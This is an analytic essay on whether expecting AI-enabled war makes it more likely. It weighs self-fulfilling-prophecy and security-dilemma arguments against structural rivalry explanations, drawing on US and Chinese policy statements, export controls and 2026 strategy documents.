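# Expectations of AI-enabled war, arms races and the regulation of military AI among great powers

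## Military AI, arms races and self-fulfilling beliefs

Military AI is artificial intelligence that armed forces use for tasks such as managing supplies, sorting intelligence, recommending targets and operating weapons. The United States, China and Russia all invest in it, and many of their officials and analysts expect it to shape the next big war. Some scholars and campaigners worry that this expectation is self-fulfilling. In their view, a government that expects an AI-enabled war prepares for one, and its rivals see the preparations and copy them, which makes the war more likely. Others think that rivalry among these states would produce the same weapons whatever anyone expected.

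### What military AI covers

Most military uses of AI are more mundane than autonomous weapons. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) lists intelligence analysis, decision support, targeting recommendations, command and control, autonomous movement and ordinary office work.

Decision-support software helps commanders understand a situation and choose what to do. Ukrainian forces, for example, use Delta, which combines reports from drones, satellites and troops on one live map. Targeting software also proposes things to hit. In the American military's Maven Smart System, image-recognition programs pick out possible targets in satellite and drone pictures for people to check. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action once someone has switched it on. In its automatic mode, the Phalanx gun on US Navy ships detects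 incoming missiles by radar and fires at them without a sailor's order.

Phalanx is decades older than today's machine learning, so a weapon can be autonomous without sophisticated AI. Phalanx also does a narrow job. Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, counts the close defence of ships, bases and vehicles against rockets and missiles among the few areas where the speed of an attack already makes automation necessary. Drones that hunt for targets on their own are more contested. Activists say militaries have used such drones in a few conflict zones, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), but nobody has yet fielded them widely.

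AI is also a general-purpose technology, closer to electricity or the combustion engine than to a tank, as Scharre puts it. Private companies fund most of its development, mainly for civilian uses. Intelligence agencies can count a rival's missiles in satellite photographs but have no comparable way to count software.

### Arms races and the security dilemma

In an arms race, two or more rivals build up arms quickly in response to each other. The usual examples are the naval contest between Britain and Germany before the First World War and the nuclear build-up of the United States and the Soviet Union. Definitions differ on how quick the build-up must be. Scharre uses one that Michael Wallace published in 1979, which requires abnormal growth in military spending in both states at once, caused by their rivalry rather than by domestic politics. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5 percent a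 year after inflation, and growth during an arms race at above 10 percent, sometimes reaching 20 or 25 percent. The two states must also be roughly comparable in strength and must shape their policies around each other. Other scholars use different thresholds or give no number at all, so two people can read the same budgets and disagree about whether an arms race is happening.

The security dilemma is a broader idea and can exist without a burst of spending. It arises when one state's efforts to protect itself make another feel less safe, and the other responds in kind. The political scientist John Herz named it in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). He described groups that live side by side with no authority above them. Even if every group wants only safety, each has to worry about attack, so it gathers power to escape the power of the others. The others then feel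 less secure and prepare for the worst, which gives the first group more reason to worry.

Scharre takes up a question raised by Charles Glaser: why should a state mind if its rival feels less safe, when an insecure rival may be easier to deter? The harm comes from the rival's response. Both states may spend heavily and end up where they began, or they may change warfare in a way that leaves both worse off. Scharre gives the example of Germany, which developed and used poison gas in the First World War partly because it feared French work on gas. The result was more suffering on both sides and no significant advantage for either.

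The British historian Herbert Butterfield developed almost the same idea as Herz at about the same time and called it "Hobbesian fear". *To Put Oneself into the Other Fellow's Place* (2008) recounts that Butterfield saw no prospect of statesmen overcoming their mutual suspicion. Herz thought that two adversaries could come to recognise each other's hostile behaviour as a defensive response to their own, although after the Cold War he lost confidence that the United States would act on that insight. The debate continues, and Rosato (2026), in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma*, is closer to Butterfield, arguing that great powers always face the dilemma and that it almost invariably makes them compete.

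### Merton's bank

The security dilemma arises from uncertainty, whereas a self-fulfilling prophecy arises from a conviction. The phrase comes from the sociologist Robert Merton, whose paper *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948) was mostly concerned with racial prejudice but opens with an invented bank run in 1932. A rumour spreads that a healthy bank is insolvent. Some depositors come to withdraw their savings, the queue frightens others into joining it, and the bank fails.

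In Merton's example of a bank run, the rumour that the bank was insolvent was false when it started. But the bank stayed sound only as long as depositors trusted it, and when enough of them lost confidence, their withdrawals caused the failure they feared. Anyone who had spread the rumour could then cite the closure as proof that they had been right, which Merton called a "reign of error". He noted that self-fulfilling predictions do not occur in nature, since predictions about Halley's comet have no effect on its orbit.

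Merton doubted that telling people the truth would stop such a process. He put his faith in institutions. In the four years around the crash of 1929, an average of 2,276 American banks suspended operations each year. In the twelve years after Congress created federal deposit insurance and passed other banking laws, the average was 28. Depositors who knew that the government would make good their savings had no reason to run. (The comparison flatters insurance somewhat, because many of the weakest banks had already closed.)

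### From depositors to armed states

Merton himself briefly applied the idea of self-fulfilling beliefs to international politics. If people believe that war between two nations is "inevitable", he argued, their representatives grow apart and answer each other's "offensive" moves with "defensive" ones. Stockpiles grow, and "eventually the anticipation of war helps create the actuality".

In a military AI version of the example, government A believes that government B is going to build autonomous weapons, so A builds its own. B had not decided whether to build them, but does so after seeing A's weapons. A then takes B's programme as proof that it was right to start early.

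From the outside, that story looks the same as one in which B had intended to build the weapons from the beginning. Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, distinguishes the two, at least in principle, by asking what B would have done if A had believed something else. If B would have held back, A's belief helped to create the threat, but if B would have built the weapons anyway, A only made an accurate forecast. For a prophecy to count as self-fulfilling, Biggs also requires that at least some of those involved misunderstand the process and think their belief merely reflects the facts. British drivers keep to the left because they expect everyone else to, but Biggs does not count this as a self-fulfilling prophecy because they know that is the reason.

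The second condition matters less for armed states. Two general staffs might understand that each is arming only because of the other, and both would still acquire the weapons. This section therefore defines a self-fulfilling prophecy slightly more loosely than Merton or Biggs does, as a belief that is false or undecided at first and causes behaviour that makes it true. "Undecided" covers cases in which A has a belief about B's plans but B has not yet settled on any.

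A belief can also be an excuse for a policy rather than its cause. Merton argued that white Americans denied Black Americans a decent education because they believed Black Americans were less intelligent. Biggs suspects that this belief was largely a rationalisation for hatred and fear, in which case correcting it would have changed little. Defence ministries may also use beliefs this way. If a ministry wants money for AI anyway and cites the expected war to get it, a more hopeful forecast would not change the budget.

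The bank is an imperfect model in two further ways. Merton could stipulate that his bank was solvent, but nobody can simply assume that a rival government is harmless. His remedy also depends on an authority over the depositors. Scharre makes a similar point about stock markets, where automated trading has contributed to sudden crashes and regulators have responded by halting trading when prices move too fast. States have no regulator over them, so any restraint has to come from the states themselves.

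A prediction can also change behaviour so that the predicted event does not happen, which Merton mentions in a footnote as the "suicidal prophecy". The AI and robotics researchers who signed a 2015 open letter were presumably hoping for this effect when they warned that a global arms race would be "virtually inevitable" if any major power pushed ahead with AI weapons. They wanted governments to hold back, but a defence planner could read the same warning as a reason to hurry.

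### Three beliefs that people run together

"AI-enabled war is coming" can mean at least three things: that militaries will adopt AI, that the great powers will race each other to adopt it, or that they will fight a war with it. These beliefs differ considerably in how self-fulfilling they could be.

The belief that armies will adopt AI is the weakest candidate for a self-fulfilling belief, because it is already correct. Armies are using AI in Ukraine and the Middle East, and they would probably have taken up such a broadly useful technology even if nobody had forecast it, much as they took up the telephone. Expectations may still affect how fast they adopt it and how many decisions they delegate to it. Chinese military writers mostly urge speed, but Zeng's *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* quotes two dissenters, Li Hao and Du Yanbo, who warn that reforms based on a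 vague idea of AI's prospects could harm the armed forces.

The belief in an AI arms race is the best candidate for a self-fulfilling belief, because states race in response to what they think other states are doing. Wang Li, of the China Electronics Technology Group, wrote in a passage translated by Zeng that the leading military powers see the future arms race as an "intelligent race", and that China "urgently needs to catch up". Lonergan quotes President Trump as saying that "whoever wins AI wins". If each government acts on such statements and then takes the other's programmes as confirmation, they will create a race even if it was avoidable. A military that expects its enemy to automate also has a reason to automate first, since machines may decide faster. Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, asked what his country would do if its competitors handed decisions to machines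 and the machines proved faster, "even if they're bad".

Once armies have adopted AI, any war they fight is close to certain to involve it, whether or not anyone believed it would. The belief that the great powers will fight one another, however, could be self-fulfilling in the way Merton described, because leaders who think war is certain could give up on diplomacy and perhaps prefer to fight early. But many other things would also have to go wrong, and the weapons built out of fear may deter an attack. The arms race alone could lead to war more directly. If both sides automate to keep pace, a clash could escalate faster than people can follow, even if neither government had expected a war.

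The three beliefs need separate evidence, because armies could buy AI without racing each other, and a race might not lead to war.

### The main actors in December 2026

The United States and China have the most advanced AI, and much of the argument is about them. Russia matters as a military power and because it can block agreement in the talks on autonomous weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), where states decide by consensus. A large group of mostly smaller states opposes these three and wants binding rules. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations before the CCW's conference in November 2026.

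By early December the United States and China were competing while also holding talks. Trump and Xi Jinping had met three times that year, most recently in Shenzhen on November 19, and were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed in Shenzhen that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). In the same week the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, and Bessent insisted that American laboratories had to keep their lead. Russia would not accept even the word "negotiate" in the CCW's final text, the treaty advocate Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, and the conference settled for two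 more years of discussion.

Observers tend to take one of three views of the military AI rivalry between great powers. Some hold that expecting an AI-enabled war makes one more likely, and that officials who call it inevitable help bring it about. Others hold that rivalry drives military AI whatever people expect, because a state with no protector has to prepare for what its rivals could do. A third group, including Scharre, denies that there is an AI arms race in the strict sense, but worries that talk of one will tempt militaries to field systems before testing them properly. Much of the disagreement is about facts, including whether fear alone can make two states arm, as some formal models suggest, and whether the American and Chinese programmes respond to each other or each mostly follow the technology and domestic politics. Observers also disagree about whether earlier arms races led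 to war or only accompanied disputes that were already heading towards it, and about how two governments that agreed to hold back could each know that the other had.

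## The view that expecting AI-enabled war makes it more likely

People who hold this view generally argue that the United States and China would compete over AI in any case, but that believing they are in a race that ends in an AI-enabled war makes them compete harder and take fewer precautions. Verity Harding, who was the AI company DeepMind's first global head of policy and now directs the AI & Geopolitics Project at Cambridge, makes a similar argument in the Bennett School of Public Policy's essay collection *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026). She accepts that nations will inevitably compete over AI but objects to calling the competition an arms race, because she thinks the term encourages nationalism and closes off opportunities for countries to work together.

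### How a forecast could bring about a war

Suppose that leaders in one country call AI-enabled war inevitable, and their military planners ask for money to prepare for it. Analysts in a rival country see the speeches and the budget but can't see what the software will do, and they conclude that the first country intends to use it in war. The rival then funds programmes of its own. When the first country's intelligence services report those programmes, its leaders take them as confirmation of their forecast. Anyone who proposes mutual limits now has to explain why the rival would honour them while it is visibly arming, and the proposal sounds naive. Without limits, the next round of planning starts from a more pessimistic forecast.

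*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes how a race in advanced AI could lead beyond a build-up of weapons to war. Automation leaves leaders less time to think in a crisis. Software is hard to count, so two governments could disagree about which of them is stronger and both go into a fight expecting to win. A government might also attack because it thought its rival was about to gain a decisive lead. Rendall and his co-authors have doubts about this last route, since leaders may dismiss superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) as science fiction and would hesitate to bomb the data centres of a nuclear-armed state. Still, they note that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis. Even if the rival had no such lead, a government that wrongly feared a disarming first strike could be just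 as quick to attack.

### Who has called it inevitable

The plainest Chinese statements come from the October 2018 meeting of the Xiangshan Forum, a security conference in Beijing. Gregory Allen's *Understanding China's AI Strategy* (2019), published by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes two of the speeches. On October 24 Major General Ding Xiangrong, deputy director of the general office of the Central Military Commission, which commands China's armed forces, said that China aimed to "narrow the gap between the Chinese military and global advanced powers". It would do this by taking advantage of a military revolution in information and "intelligent" technology, which he said was already under way. The next day Zeng Yi, a senior executive at China's third-largest defence company, called the growing military use of AI "inevitable". "In future battlegrounds,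 there will be no people fighting," he said, and he predicted that lethal autonomous weapons would be commonplace by 2025. No military had fielded such weapons widely by late 2026.

After four trips to China in the second half of 2018, Allen concluded that most of its leaders shared Zeng Yi's expectation and were acting on it. Many also disliked where it led. One official told him that AI would "lower the threshold of military action", because a state that sends machines risks fewer of its own people. Yao Yunzhu, a retired major general, made the same point at the Xiangshan Forum, according to the South China Morning Post. In July 2018 Fu Ying, a senior legislator, called for cooperation, and in September an influential government think tank urged Beijing to avoid AI arms races. Allen did not consider these worries hypocritical. He observed that governments have often lamented an arms race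 while taking an energetic part in it. People who think they have no choice could be expected to act in roughly this way.

American statements tend to be calls for action rather than forecasts. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* collects several. In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, an advisory body led by the former Google chief Eric Schmidt, warned that "China's plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans" and asked for a fivefold increase in the Pentagon's spending on AI. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told a congressional subcommittee that the country quickest to integrate new technology into warfare would win. In January 2025, the day after attending President Trump's inauguration, Wang took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War".

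The government has since adopted much of this language. In 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended that the United States start a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, as quoted in Lawfare, the administration called it "imperative" that America and its allies win the race. Trump said in September 2026 that whoever wins AI wins. The same month, in the American military journal *Joint Force Quarterly*, Grossman and Goldman (2026) wrote in *From Data to Victory* that AI had reached a "tipping point" and was spreading into new military uses. In their subtitle they call the contest a race for analytic superiority in warfare.

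None of these speakers said that the United States and China were bound to fight each other. Ding and Zeng Yi thought that armies would inevitably adopt AI, and the Americans mostly thought that a race was under way and that their side had to win it. The statements are therefore good evidence that the speakers held two of the beliefs that people conflate when they talk about "AI-enabled war", but poor evidence that they held the third and most dangerous one, that war is inevitable. Several of the speakers also stood to benefit from being believed.

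### Budgets, translators and suspicion

As the warnings multiplied, the Pentagon's request for AI money rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, Transformer reports, and some of the people giving the warnings profited. Scale AI won a $249 million contract in 2022. The software company Palantir, whose chief executive Alex Karp argues that either America or its adversaries will own AI, won contracts worth up to $10 billion. The timing is consistent with the warnings having raised the budget, but it does not prove that they did. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and its release might have made a defence ministry want more AI even if it had no view about China.

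Allen found that Chinese government organisations routinely translate, circulate and analyse American official and think-tank reports on AI, and that their own reports often cite them. An executive who exaggerates the Chinese threat to a congressional committee may be thinking only about his next contract, but officials in Beijing can take his testimony as evidence of what America intends. The American side also has to rely partly on guesswork. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick 2024) describes an American security establishment that worries about falling behind China in military AI, and adds that it is difficult to tell where either military stands.

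It is harder to establish whether China's military programmes then grew in response to American ones, although Jinghan Zeng's study of Chinese articles bears directly on the question. Beijing's first public response to the Action Plan was diplomatic. On July 26, 2025, three days after the plan came out, China published its own global action plan, which called for international cooperation on developing and regulating AI.

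The offer persuaded few people in Washington. The National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank, argues that rules of the kind China proposes would do little to reduce the rivalry and would mostly constrain America, because China has a history of taking the benefits of trade agreements while dodging the obligations. NIPP (2026) therefore fits poorly with the idea that race talk makes cooperation look naive, since the institute bases its distrust on its reading of China's past conduct, and that reading might be correct.

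Other dismissals were less well supported. When Senator Bernie Sanders appeared with two Chinese scientists on Capitol Hill in 2026 to ask for more cooperation on regulating AI, conservatives accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials, and the head of a Meta-funded lobby group said that lawmakers like him were walking into a propaganda campaign. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any country except the United States set the global standard. But in November Bessent also announced that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. Suspicion did not prevent that agreement, though it may make such agreements harder to defend at home.

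The best evidence that American talk weakens the case for restraint inside China is one remark, which Transformer relays from the policy researcher Samm Sacks. Sacks was at a conference in Shanghai when the Action Plan came out, opening with the declaration that the United States was in a race for global dominance. At one of the meetings there, a Chinese participant said the document made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is an anecdote, but it describes exactly how one side's announcement can weaken the people who might have slowed the other side down.

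### A fiction that could come true

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, made an early case against describing AI development as a race. They distinguished the dangers of race rhetoric from those of an actual race, and worried that between them these could tempt developers to cut corners on safety and governance or raise the risk of conflict. They also discussed how AI researchers could respond, and outlined other ways of describing AI development that might encourage collaboration. But they wrote that the rhetoric also reflected real changes in strategy, as companies competed for a small pool of talented researchers and China announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI.

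In later work, Ó hÉigeartaigh more bluntly calls the story of a US-China race for decisive strategic advantage, a lead that nobody else could ever close, a "dangerous fiction", and warns that it could be self-fulfilling. With Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, he has also traced how technology companies used the story to ask for military partnerships, export controls and lighter regulation. The Transformer article, by one of the four, gives an early example. In 2017, Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project". To keep pace with it, he said, OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2024, the congressional commission recommended an American Manhattan Project for AGI.

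There is fairly good evidence that China was not running that race. Its AI+ Initiative, the country's most comprehensive AI strategy, does not mention AGI or superintelligence and is mainly about spreading AI through the economy. Beijing's March 2026 five-year plan says only that the country will "explore development paths" for general AI. The government has made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, which any serious state project to build AGI would need. Zhipu AI, one of the Chinese companies that do want to build AGI, had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. Rendall and colleagues also judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and they advise Washington not to provoke it into starting.

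A self-fulfilling prophecy must be false or undecided at first, and the American belief in a race to AGI seems to have met that condition. But the belief that China would build AI for war was mostly right from the start. China's national AI plan of 2017 already called for moving AI quickly into defence, Ding and Zeng Yi described their ambitions at a public conference, and Allen found Chinese companies exporting armed drones that they advertised as capable of autonomous precision strikes. In 2018, China may not yet have settled how fast to go and how many decisions to leave to machines, and American behaviour could still have influenced those choices.

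### Safety given up for speed

The belief in a race can also damage the country that holds it, whatever the rival does. Khlaaf and West (2025) make this argument about the United States in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, using the example of Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and thought President Truman was right to use the bomb. Starr later formalised the first methods for deciding how much danger from a technology a society should tolerate, and he did so while the country was in an actual nuclear arms race. For nuclear power, he recommended an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, comparable to the routine risks people already accept. He thought engineers in a democracy should measure the risks and leave others to decide what was acceptable.

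Khlaaf and West argue that AI companies and some AI safety organisations now cite a supposed race with China as a reason to drop those methods and set looser standards of their own for military AI. They fear that armed forces will come to depend on models that make unpredictable mistakes and that adversaries can manipulate. This could weaken the American military, so the fear of falling behind China could be self-fulfilling even if China did nothing in response. It would become a cause of war only if an unreliable system misled a commander or fired by mistake during a confrontation. Khlaaf and West mention deadly strategic errors as one possible outcome.

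*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) traces the same reasoning in civilian law. Abiri calls it the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win. In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said at a summit in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry. That May, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, which never became law. Its supporters warned that America would otherwise lose the arms race to China. OpenAI has told the US government that the Chinese Communist Party is determined to overtake America by 2030.

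Abiri accepts for the sake of argument that there is a race and asks whether deregulation would help win it. He thinks three things would have to be true. A lead gained by moving fast would have to last, but the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. Regulation would have to slow companies down a lot, but research on environmental rules, the closest well-studied case, generally finds small effects on competitiveness. And the country would have to end up safer overall, which Abiri denies because the same capabilities soon reach adversaries, criminals and terrorists. If each government drops its safeguards because it expects the others to, all of them become more vulnerable.

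His first point can also support the opposing view. A government that learns its lead is down to two percent may well decide to develop AI faster. Abiri would answer that no amount of speed can secure a lasting lead, but that would do little to reassure an official who thinks even a few months' lead could matter in a war.

### Would they have done it anyway?

This view is right only if beliefs change decisions beyond what the rivals' capabilities and interests already explain. The ideal test would compare two American governments that faced the same China with the same technology but had different expectations. The last two administrations offer a rough version of this comparison. Key officials under President Biden came to think that AGI could arrive soon and give whoever had it lasting dominance, and they tried to keep advanced chips out of China. Several of Trump's officials thought imminent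 AGI was a fantasy. For David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, winning meant that the world ran on American technology, and he preferred Chinese AI to run on American chips rather than Chinese ones. In May 2025, two days before a Biden-era rule on the diffusion of AI was due to take effect, the Commerce Department withdrew it, saying it would have "stifled American innovation", according to NIPP.

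That looks like a case of beliefs changing policy, but not a clear one. Each administration listened to different companies, and the chipmaker Nvidia had an obvious interest in selling to China. By November 2026 the Trump administration was also tightening chip restrictions. Both administrations assumed there was a race and differed over how to win it, so the comparison is not evidence of what a government that did not believe in the race would have done.

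Sceptics can accept nearly all of this evidence and still say that talk of AI-enabled war only reflects the rivalry between the great powers. The United States and China are at odds over Taiwan and over military power in the Pacific, and such rivals would buy AI weapons and make alarming speeches even if the speeches didn't cause the purchases. Advances in technology can also push them to arm without predictions of war or threats from a rival. A few months after DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, a publication from the Chinese military's joint command centre argued that the victory had shown AI's "enormous potential" in combat command. The historical link between arms races and war is also strongest where the states were already rivals, according to *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026). This is what one would expect if rivalry caused both.

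The best reply is that rivals still have many choices. Starr's safety standards date from a contest at least as bitter as the present one, so hostility alone does not force a country to relax its precautions against accidents. Harding similarly cites the space race as a high-stakes rivalry that diplomacy turned into a framework of rules. She warns that a race with no known finish line leaves leaders with one rule, "don't slow down, and don't help anyone else speed up", as quoted in Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*. How much choice rivals have also depends on what each side wants. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, in which each state would rather hold back as long as the other does. If that is right, the outcome depends largely on what each government expects the other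 to do.

A second reply is that race talk can have effects even when it is insincere. Merton's bank would still have failed if the person who started the rumour had known it was false. An American contractor may invoke China only because, as the policy researcher Samm Sacks puts it, one can "attach the word China to anything" in Washington and get it done. Officials in Beijing who read the contractor's testimony cannot reliably tell whether he means it, and a cautious planner will assume he does.

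Lawrence Freedman, a historian of strategy at King's College London, argues that states can become locked into competitions that owe as much to domestic pressures as to geopolitical need, according to the Bennett School of Public Policy's summary of his essay. That counts against the idea that rivalry explains everything. But if contractors, ministries and politicians want military AI programmes for their own reasons, a calmer forecast about China would not do much to stop them.

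## The view that rivalry drives military AI whatever people expect

People who hold this view expect the United States and China to go on building military AI even if their officials stop predicting an AI-enabled war. The two governments have incompatible aims, above all over Taiwan, and each knows that AI could help the other prevail. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026), the source of the National Institute for Public Policy's warnings about Chinese promises, is the bluntest recent statement of this view. It draws on the strategist Colin Gray, who argued in the early 1970s that arms races are about politics. It argues that Washington and Beijing disagree about how the world should be ordered, and that AI is a means of gaining the power to order it.

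Dodge and Hochberg find official American statements about China too mild. They complain that the AI Action Plan of July 2025 mentions China only twice, and that the 2026 National Defense Strategy has no basis for claiming that a "decent peace" acceptable to China is possible. They argue that whether China is at peace depends on what the Chinese Communist Party decides, not on American policy documents.

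### Four reasons to arm

The first reason is that nobody can make great powers keep their promises. Scholars of international relations call this lack of any authority above states "anarchy", and the realist school builds on it. Offensive realists such as John Mearsheimer think that even a state that wants only to survive should gather as much power as it can. Defensive realists think this can backfire, because it frightens other states into allying against the strongest. But both expect a careful government to rely on its own strength rather than a rival's promises.

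*Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race* (Kot, 2025), an Oxford master's thesis, recounts a history that fits this view well. In the 1980s the United States wanted a stronger China as a counterweight to the Soviet Union and gave China military technology through an official assistance programme. After the killing of protesters around Tiananmen Square in 1989, the collapse of the Soviet Union and a crisis over Taiwan in 1995 and 1996, American and Chinese interests no longer matched, although the same party still ruled in Beijing. American officials began to worry about the army they had helped to modernise.

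Military AI also promises large gains. Commanders hope it will help them decide faster and with better information. The Pentagon's plan for Joint All-Domain Command and Control, for example, would connect the sensors of all the American armed services, use AI to find targets in the data and recommend a weapon for each. In the war with Iran in 2026, the Pentagon said it hit more than 2,000 targets in four days. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, Niall Ferguson (2026), a historian at Stanford's Hoover Institution, quotes a Financial Times report that American forces were using the Maven targeting system together with Claude, a commercial AI model made by Anthropic. He thinks such reports almost certainly exaggerate AI's contribution but almost certainly frighten America's adversaries. If he is right, some of the fear comes from the publicity rather than from what the software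 can do, which fits the self-fulfilling account better than this one.

A third argument is that the technology will advance even if defence ministries do nothing. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that an unreleased model, Mythos Preview, had found thousands of unknown security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Dodge and Hochberg conclude that one private company can now produce more offensive cyber capability than a state can. Ferguson reports that Anthropic expected foreign and freely available models to catch up within 6 to 18 months. A government that cancelled all its military AI projects would still face rivals who could use such products in war.

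A side that holds back alone may lose a war, so each side arms whatever it expects of the other. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Dodge and Hochberg give the example of Germany after the First World War, which broke the limits that the Treaty of Versailles put on its forces. The other signatories knew and did nothing, and the democracies were still short of arms after Hitler came to power.

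These arguments do not depend on one another. The commercial one would hold even between friendly states, since any army would want software that good. The argument about restraint is more fragile because it assumes that a state would rather arm even when its rival holds back. Katzke and Futerman reject that assumption, calling the race to superintelligence a trust dilemma.

### Telling civilian AI from military AI

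Even a government with no hostile plans would have trouble proving it. Kot explains this through dual-use distinguishability, or how easily one state can tell whether another is using a technology for civilian or military purposes. An order for radiation-hardened electronics suggests military use, since few civilian products need them, but an order for ordinary AI chips reveals almost nothing, because the same chips could train a shopping assistant or a targeting program.

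Suppose one country watches another build an enormous data centre. The builder says it only wants to sell software, and that may be true. But a builder with military plans would put up the same data centre and offer the same assurances, so the observer learns very little from them. If the observer trusts a hostile builder, it could lose a war. If it distrusts a harmless one, it loses some trade and goodwill. It therefore has good reason to treat the data centre as a military asset, and it cuts off the builder's supply of chips or speeds up its own programmes. Even a harmless builder then has reason to be afraid, and this can happen without either country believing that war is inevitable.

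Kot argues that observers also look at which country owns the technology. Taiwan's long dominance of advanced chipmaking troubles Washington much less than China's technological rise does. He thinks a country raises suspicion if its civilian and military industries have close ties, or if its private firms cannot easily refuse the state. China has become more suspect on both counts. Under Xi Jinping it has pursued "military-civil fusion", a policy of drawing civilian companies and their technology into military modernisation, and the Communist Party has tightened its hold on private business.

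American export rules changed accordingly. In 1996 buyers in China could import American computers without a licence up to a certain power, and the limit was more than three times as high for civilian buyers as for military ones. That rule made sense only if officials could tell the two kinds of buyer apart. Later they tried to distinguish them company by company, using the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts sales of American technology to listed organisations. Kot counted 132 Chinese entries for military reasons in May 2019 and 712 in March 2025. By October 2022 Washington had largely given up on telling buyers apart, and it restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking tools to China as a whole.

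Kot supports the structural view only in part. He is a defensive realist who thinks states can sometimes reassure each other, and he treats distinguishability as a matter of interpretation rather than physical fact. He cites research finding that public and private institutions mix more deeply in American defence innovation than in Chinese, so Chinese planners have as much reason to suspect American technology companies as the Pentagon has to suspect Chinese ones. Some of the American suspicions were also contestable. The Pentagon put Xiaomi, a smartphone maker, on a list of Chinese military companies, then removed it after Xiaomi sued.

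He also concedes that hostility might cause both the export controls and the belief that civilian and military technology are impossible to separate. One of his own examples supports this possibility. A declaration on naval war, signed in London in 1909, sorted cargoes into goods for war, goods that could serve war or peace, and goods that ships could carry freely. When the First World War broke out, the belligerents dropped these distinctions at once, since any trade freed resources for the enemy's war effort. This roughly fits the structural view, because the states had become enemies while the cargoes were no harder to identify than before.

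### Official policy in 2026

The American government has given orders that fit this view closely. On January 9, 2026, the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, issued an AI strategy in which Secretary Pete Hegseth told it to become an "AI-first" fighting force (Department of War 2026). According to the law firm Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), the strategy was one of three coordinated memoranda, which Hegseth followed with a speech on January 12.

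The strategy sets up seven projects, each under a single leader who reports progress every month and has six months to produce a first demonstration. One, Swarm Forge, pairs elite units with technology companies to test ways of fighting with and against AI. Agent Network develops AI agents for managing battles, from planning a campaign to carrying out a strike. Open Arsenal is supposed to turn technical intelligence into weapons "in hours not years". GenAI.mil gives the department's three million military and civilian staff access to leading commercial models.

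Hegseth also tried to remove whatever might slow these projects down. He wants the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release. A "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly can waive any requirement not set by statute, and new AI contracts must let the department put a model to "any lawful use". Military exercises that make no meaningful use of AI may lose funding. He wrote that "Military AI is going to be a race for the foreseeable future" and told the department to worry more about moving too slowly than about "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not fully do what its users intend.

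The unclassified text of Hegseth's memo never names China or any other rival. Hegseth wrote that the pace of innovation in American companies was driving the race, which supports the argument that commercial technology leads armies to adopt AI. But he also predicted a race and concluded from this that his department should accept less reliable machines, as people who worry about self-fulfilling beliefs would expect. We can't tell from the memo which explanation is right, because an official would give the same orders whether the race was real or imagined.

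Other parts of the American government also backed military AI. In April the Department of the Air Force's *DAF releases data, AI strategies to accelerate military dominance* announced plans aligned with Hegseth's and promised an advantage over "near-peer adversaries". Both armed services committees in Congress had already included instructions to adopt commercial AI in their drafts of the 2026 defence bill, according to *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, from INSS at the National Defense University in Washington.

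China's legislature adopted the country's new five-year plan in March 2026. EUCLERA's English translation, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, describes rivalry between major countries as "more intricate and intense than ever" and warns of growing threats from hegemony and power politics. Under the defence chapters, China is to "fast-track the development of unmanned, intelligent combat forces and counter-capabilities". The mention of counter-capabilities suggests that the planners also expect China to face such forces.

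The plan also repeats a formula from Chinese military doctrine, under which the armed forces develop through mechanization, informatization and intelligentization at the same time. Mechanized war relies on engines and armour, informatized war on networks and sensors, and intelligentized war on AI. Nishanth P (2026), in *China's new five-year plan reinforces PLA shift to 'intelligentised' warfare*, reads the plan as prioritizing intelligentization.

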